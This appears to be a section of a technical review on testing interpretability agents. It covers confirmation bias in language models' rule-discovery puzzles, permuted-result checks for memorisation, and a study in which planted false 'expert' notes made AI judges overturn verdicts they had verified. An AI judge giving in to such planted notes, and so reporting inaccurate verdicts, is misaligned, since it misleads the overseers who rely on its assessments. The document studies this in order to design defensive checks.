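Wason's students mostly tried numbers that fitted the rule they had in mind. To test whether language models do the same, Jhaveri and colleagues gave them 80 puzzles with 16 hidden rules. The model receives three numbers that fit the rule, gives its best guess at the rule, proposes three new numbers and is told whether they fit. It then guesses again, and the cycle repeats for 45 rounds. The model is never told whether a guess is right, but the puzzle counts as solved if any guess is correct.

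The researchers used another model to turn each guess into a short program, which checked whether the next three numbers fitted it. A test is compatible if the numbers fit the current guess and incompatible if they don't. The measure of bias is the ratio between the two, counted up to the first correct guess:

I:C = (number of incompatible tests) / (number of compatible tests)

With a plain prompt, all eleven models used fewer incompatible tests than compatible ones, with ratios from 0.14 to 0.72. At 0.14, about one test in eight is incompatible. Success ranged from 6% to 73%, and the best model reached 78% with an extra instruction. The eleven include three Qwen3 models counted twice, once with reasoning traces (passages where a model works through a problem before answering) and once without.

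Models with higher ratios tended to solve more puzzles, but the ratio doesn't fully explain their success. Reasoning traces raised Qwen3-32B's success from 33% to 41% while its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14, so the traces must have helped in some way other than raising the ratio.

GPT-4o solved nine puzzles, all with its first guess, before it had tested anything. In the other 71, it did not find the rule in 45 rounds of testing. An agent that describes a unit correctly may likewise have got the answer from the top images and learned nothing from its experiments.

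### Two prompts that change the tests

Suppose the starting numbers are 12, −36 and −36, and the hidden rule is that all three are even. A model guesses that the last two numbers must be equal. If it tests 2, 4, 4 and then 4, 6, 6, the answer is "yes" both times, and it keeps the wrong guess.

Jhaveri and colleagues tried two prompts that psychologists had developed for people. The Dual-Goal prompt uses the labels from the 1980 experiment in Section 2, DAX for numbers that fit the rule and MED for all others, and asks the model for a rule for each. The model now also guesses a rule for MED, that the last two numbers differ. If it tests that guess with 2, 4, 6, the answer is "DAX", which refutes both guesses.

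The Think-in-Opposites prompt is an instruction to pick one feature of an example and test numbers that are opposite in that feature. If they still fit the rule, the feature probably doesn't matter. For the stripe unit, an agent could start with a zebra, pick "animal" as the feature, and test a striped sofa. The prompt doesn't specify which feature to pick, though. An agent that picked "standing up" would test a zebra lying down and learn very little.

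The average success rates were:

| Models | Plain prompt | Dual-Goal | Think-in-Opposites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with reasoning traces | 42% | 57% | 55% |
| Five without | 19% | 13% | 25% |

The paper reports that the prompts raised average success from 42% to 56%, but those figures match only the models with reasoning traces. Across all eleven models, success rose from 32% to 39%. Dual-Goal lowered success for three of the five models without traces, with the largest drop in Qwen3-32B, from 33% to 10%. Think-in-Opposites helped these five models slightly without clearly changing their ratio, so the improvement may not have come from less biased testing.

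The better prompt also depended on the rule. When the rule concerned positive and negative numbers, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 6 of 15 puzzles with the plain prompt, 14 with Dual-Goal and 6 with Think-in-Opposites. When it concerned odd and even numbers, the model solved 13, 8 and 14, respectively. A tester who tries only one such prompt could easily overgeneralize.

Jhaveri and colleagues also tested whether the benefit carries over to another task, in which certain objects switch on a machine. Depending on the puzzle, one such object is enough, all are necessary, or exactly one must be present. The task resembles the classifiers with two causes in Section 7. Think-in-Opposites raised success by 9 percentage points for models with reasoning traces and made no difference for models without them.

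Training a model to test this way had mixed results. Qwen3-8B learned from a larger model's tests on the number puzzles, and its success rate on those puzzles rose from 21% to 59%. On the machine task it rose only from 32% to 38%, which could be chance. The larger Qwen3-32B, trained on its own Think-in-Opposites tests, improved from 57% to 77% on the machine task. An agent that tests well on puzzles may therefore need a separate check on images. The study's models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

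### Why the ratio doesn't transfer directly to images

Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge Klayman and Ha's objection that compatible tests can also refute a guess if the hidden rule is narrower than the guess. They kept Wason's measure because their hidden rules are generally broad. Incompatible tests are more useful for broad rules, since triples that don't fit a narrow guess often still fit the rule. For example, about 88% of random triples fit the rule "at least one odd number".

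The stripe unit is much harder to test this way because it fires on only 0.8% of the photographs without zebras in Section 6's collection of 50,000. An agent could run dozens of incompatible tests at random and see no response. If the agent's description of the unit were too broad, these tests couldn't refute it.

A higher ratio didn't always help, even with numbers. In one version of the task, the researchers gave the model twelve possible rules, told it they were equally likely, and allowed only four tests. Think-in-Opposites more than doubled the ratio for Qwen3-14B, from 0.87 to 1.91, but success stayed at 79%. The researchers think the task was too simple for strategy to matter much. Another possible reason is that once the possible rules are known, the best test is one for which they predict different results, whether or not it fits the current guess.

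### Whether the agent uses its results

Choosing good tests doesn't help if the agent ignores the results. Haklay and colleagues built an agent to explain language-model circuits and gave it instructions that should have prevented this. In each round, it read the latest results, listed three to five hypotheses that could explain them, and designed experiments to "refine or falsify" the hypotheses. It averaged 4.5 rounds per component but did only about as well as the one-step baseline in Section 7.

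The researchers don't dismiss the experiments, which led to a discovery that the baseline had no way to make. One component helps a model complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The agent tried other verbs, then three people instead of two, then companies instead of people, and found that the component responded only to human names.

The scoring gave no credit for this work. Another language model, GPT-5, matched each explanation to the closest of only six published for this circuit, so an explanation that was too narrow or lacked evidence could still match the right one. Haklay and colleagues argue that scoring only the final answer ignores how the agent reached it, because two researchers can reach the same conclusion by very different routes.

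*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* seems to report a clearer benefit from repeated testing, but its comparison favors the revised descriptions. Its agent began with a one-step description and revised it up to four times. One of the revised versions scored best for 64 to 83% of features, depending on the language model. The agent had used the same measures to guide its revisions, and several revised versions were compared with one original. If all five versions were equally good, a revised one would score best 80% of the time by chance. A fairer test would compare only the final version with the original, on new data.

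### Remembered answers and permuted results

The agent's score could also have come from memory. Claude Opus 4.1 could reproduce the circuit for completing names from memory, and GPT-5, which did the scoring, could also reproduce much of it.

Reading the agent's transcripts would not have exposed this. Claude never mentioned during the analysis that it recognised the task, its explanations mostly used different terms from those in the original paper, and it still got some components wrong.

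To find out whether the agent relied on memory or evidence, the researchers spoiled the evidence. They shuffled each tool's results at random and mixed them with the real ones:

mixed result = (1 − α) × real result + α × permuted result

The agent sees the real results at α = 0 and only shuffled ones at α = 1. The researchers ran the agent and the one-step baseline on the name circuit at seven values of α, with three repeats each. Accuracy hardly changed at lower values but dropped substantially above 0.7. A model reciting from memory would have kept its score, so both systems must have relied heavily on the results.

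The flat part of the curve is harder to interpret. Haklay and colleagues point out that the systems may have used their memory there, or may have recovered the real pattern despite the noise. A simplified calculation shows that the second explanation is plausible. If the results were activations on a large set of images, the correlation between mixed and real results would be about

r = (1 − α) / √((1 − α)² + α²)

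This gives 0.71 at α = 0.5, 0.39 at α = 0.7 and 0.11 at α = 0.9. An agent with no memory of the answer could therefore still find a pattern at 0.5, and perhaps at 0.7. The experiment also covers only one circuit, and the agent may have relied on memory to a different extent for the others.

### When a judge defers to a note

An agent can also choose suitable tests and read the results correctly, but still reach the wrong verdict because someone suggested it. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) studied this in language models that judge whether another agent has completed a task. The judges could check the work themselves, for example by running code or opening a database.

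Each judge first assessed a piece of work three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then repeated this with a note claiming that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. Across four judges and five datasets, the note overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts. Some verdicts might have changed without the note, but taking the majority of three should have limited this.

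In one example, an agent had to move 200 rows of data into a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived, but failed the work anyway because the note had said it was incomplete. Three language models compared the judges' behaviour with and without the note. They classified 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's harmful reversals and 75% of Claude Opus 4.7's as cases like this, in which the judge found the right answer and then deferred to the note. The exact shares are uncertain because Opus 4.7 was one of the three classifiers.

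These two judges changed correct verdicts more often in runs where they took more investigative steps, though this may be because harder cases need more steps. The other two judges changed correct verdicts less often in runs with more steps.

In a related test, Brown and colleagues had Sonnet 4.6 mark which kinds of error a piece of work contained. A note that asserted an error was present influenced the model far more than one that asked it to check. Notes attributed to an expert had the most influence. Those attributed to an earlier language model had the least, but their effect was still substantial.

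For Sonnet 4.6, adding one line that told the judge to distrust earlier verdicts cut the share of correct verdicts overturned by a wrong note from 18% to 5%. But the line also cut the share of wrong verdicts corrected by a right note, from 30% to 12%. About a third of the helpful corrections came from better investigation, so the researchers want judges to weigh an earlier verdict against the evidence instead of never seeing it.

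### Checks for an agent that studies vision units

These studies suggest five checks. Researchers have tried parts of each, but its value for vision units is mostly an inference:

| Check | What researchers have tried | What is still an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Record predictions before each run | Jhaveri and colleagues collected a guess before every test | That this improves descriptions of vision units |
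| Count tests that could refute the description | The same study counted incompatible tests | Counting only tests on which a rival disagrees |
| Use separate models to propose and refute | SAIA had a separate model write the prompts for its self-check | Giving one model the sole task of finding counterexamples |
| Hide the description from whoever labels images | MAIA used a describer without access to earlier experiments | Hiding the description among decoy questions |
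| Supply permuted activations | Haklay and colleagues permuted results for a language-model circuit | Using this on vision units and measuring confidence |

Before measuring an activation, the software should save the current description, the image and whether the agent expects the unit to fire. The agent should make its prediction after seeing the finished image, because the generator may not have drawn what the prompt asked for. If the agent predicts that the unit will fire on a zebra in a stable and it doesn't, the saved prediction prevents the agent from later claiming that its description had always excluded stables.

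Reconstructing the agent's hypothesis afterwards is less reliable. For each of 100 guesses by Qwen3-8B, Jhaveri and colleagues asked the model for its guess ten more times from the same point in the puzzle. The new answers matched the original 82% of the time.

For each test image, the agent's log should name a rival description that predicts a different result, because the I:C ratio doesn't show whether any test could reveal that the agent's description is too narrow. Suppose an agent has described the stripe unit as "zebras" and tests twelve zebras, six plain objects and two striped shirts. Its I:C ratio is 8/12, or 0.67. Replacing the shirts with two grey walls leaves the ratio unchanged, but then no test could show that "zebras" is too narrow. The shirts could show this because the unit should fire on them if it responds to stripes but not if it responds only to zebras, whereas both descriptions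 predict the same result for the walls.

The tester should also report how many of these images fit the description and how many don't, because the two groups expose different errors. The agent shouldn't be the only source of rivals, since it could name implausible ones to raise its count.

One model can propose a description while a second looks only for images that contradict it. Brown and colleagues' results suggest giving the second model the description as a question, without the first model's confidence or reasoning. "Check whether this unit responds to zebras" is safer than "We have established that this unit responds to zebras." The second model shouldn't judge its own counterexamples, because being assigned to find them may bias it toward accepting weak ones. The tester can check the second model on descriptions known to be wrong, as in Section 6.

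A tester can check the agent that makes the final decision by planting a false note from an "expert". On synthetic units with known answers, the tester runs the decision step with and without the note and counts how many correct decisions change. None of these studies ran this test with descriptions of units.

The labeller should see neither the unit's description nor its activations. A separate step, also without access to the activations, then compares the labels with the description, and ordinary code calculates precision and recall. One argument against hiding earlier verdicts from a judge is that an expert's verdict can be evidence about whether a task is complete. That argument has less force here because a unit's description isn't evidence about what a picture shows.

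The tester can ask the labeller the same questions about every image, such as whether it shows a zebra, stripes, a wheel or dry grass. The labeller then looks for stripes without knowing which answer matters, and is less likely to overlook a detail such as a striped cuff.

**Permuted activations.** For some real units, the tester shuffles each unit's recorded activations among the probe images, so the "top images" are random photographs. When the agent makes a new image, the software returns one of the unit's recorded activations at random, and returns the same number if the agent tries that image again. The agent gets the same instructions as for unshuffled units, which must allow it to answer that no description fits.

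With a top-1% threshold, a new image has a 1% chance of making such a unit "fire". If the agent sees a few boats among the random top images and generates ten more, there is a 90% chance that none of them will make the unit fire. An agent that still reports "boats" with confidence is ignoring its results.

The tester can compare how often the agent gives a confident description for real and for shuffled units. If it does so for 18 of 20 real units and 12 of 20 shuffled ones, a confident description is only 1.5 times as likely for a real unit, so it is weak evidence of a real pattern. If it does so for just one of the shuffled units, the ratio rises to 18, though both ratios are rough with only 20 units of each kind. An agent that passes this check could still describe the stripe unit as "zebras", because the real activations on zebra images support that description.
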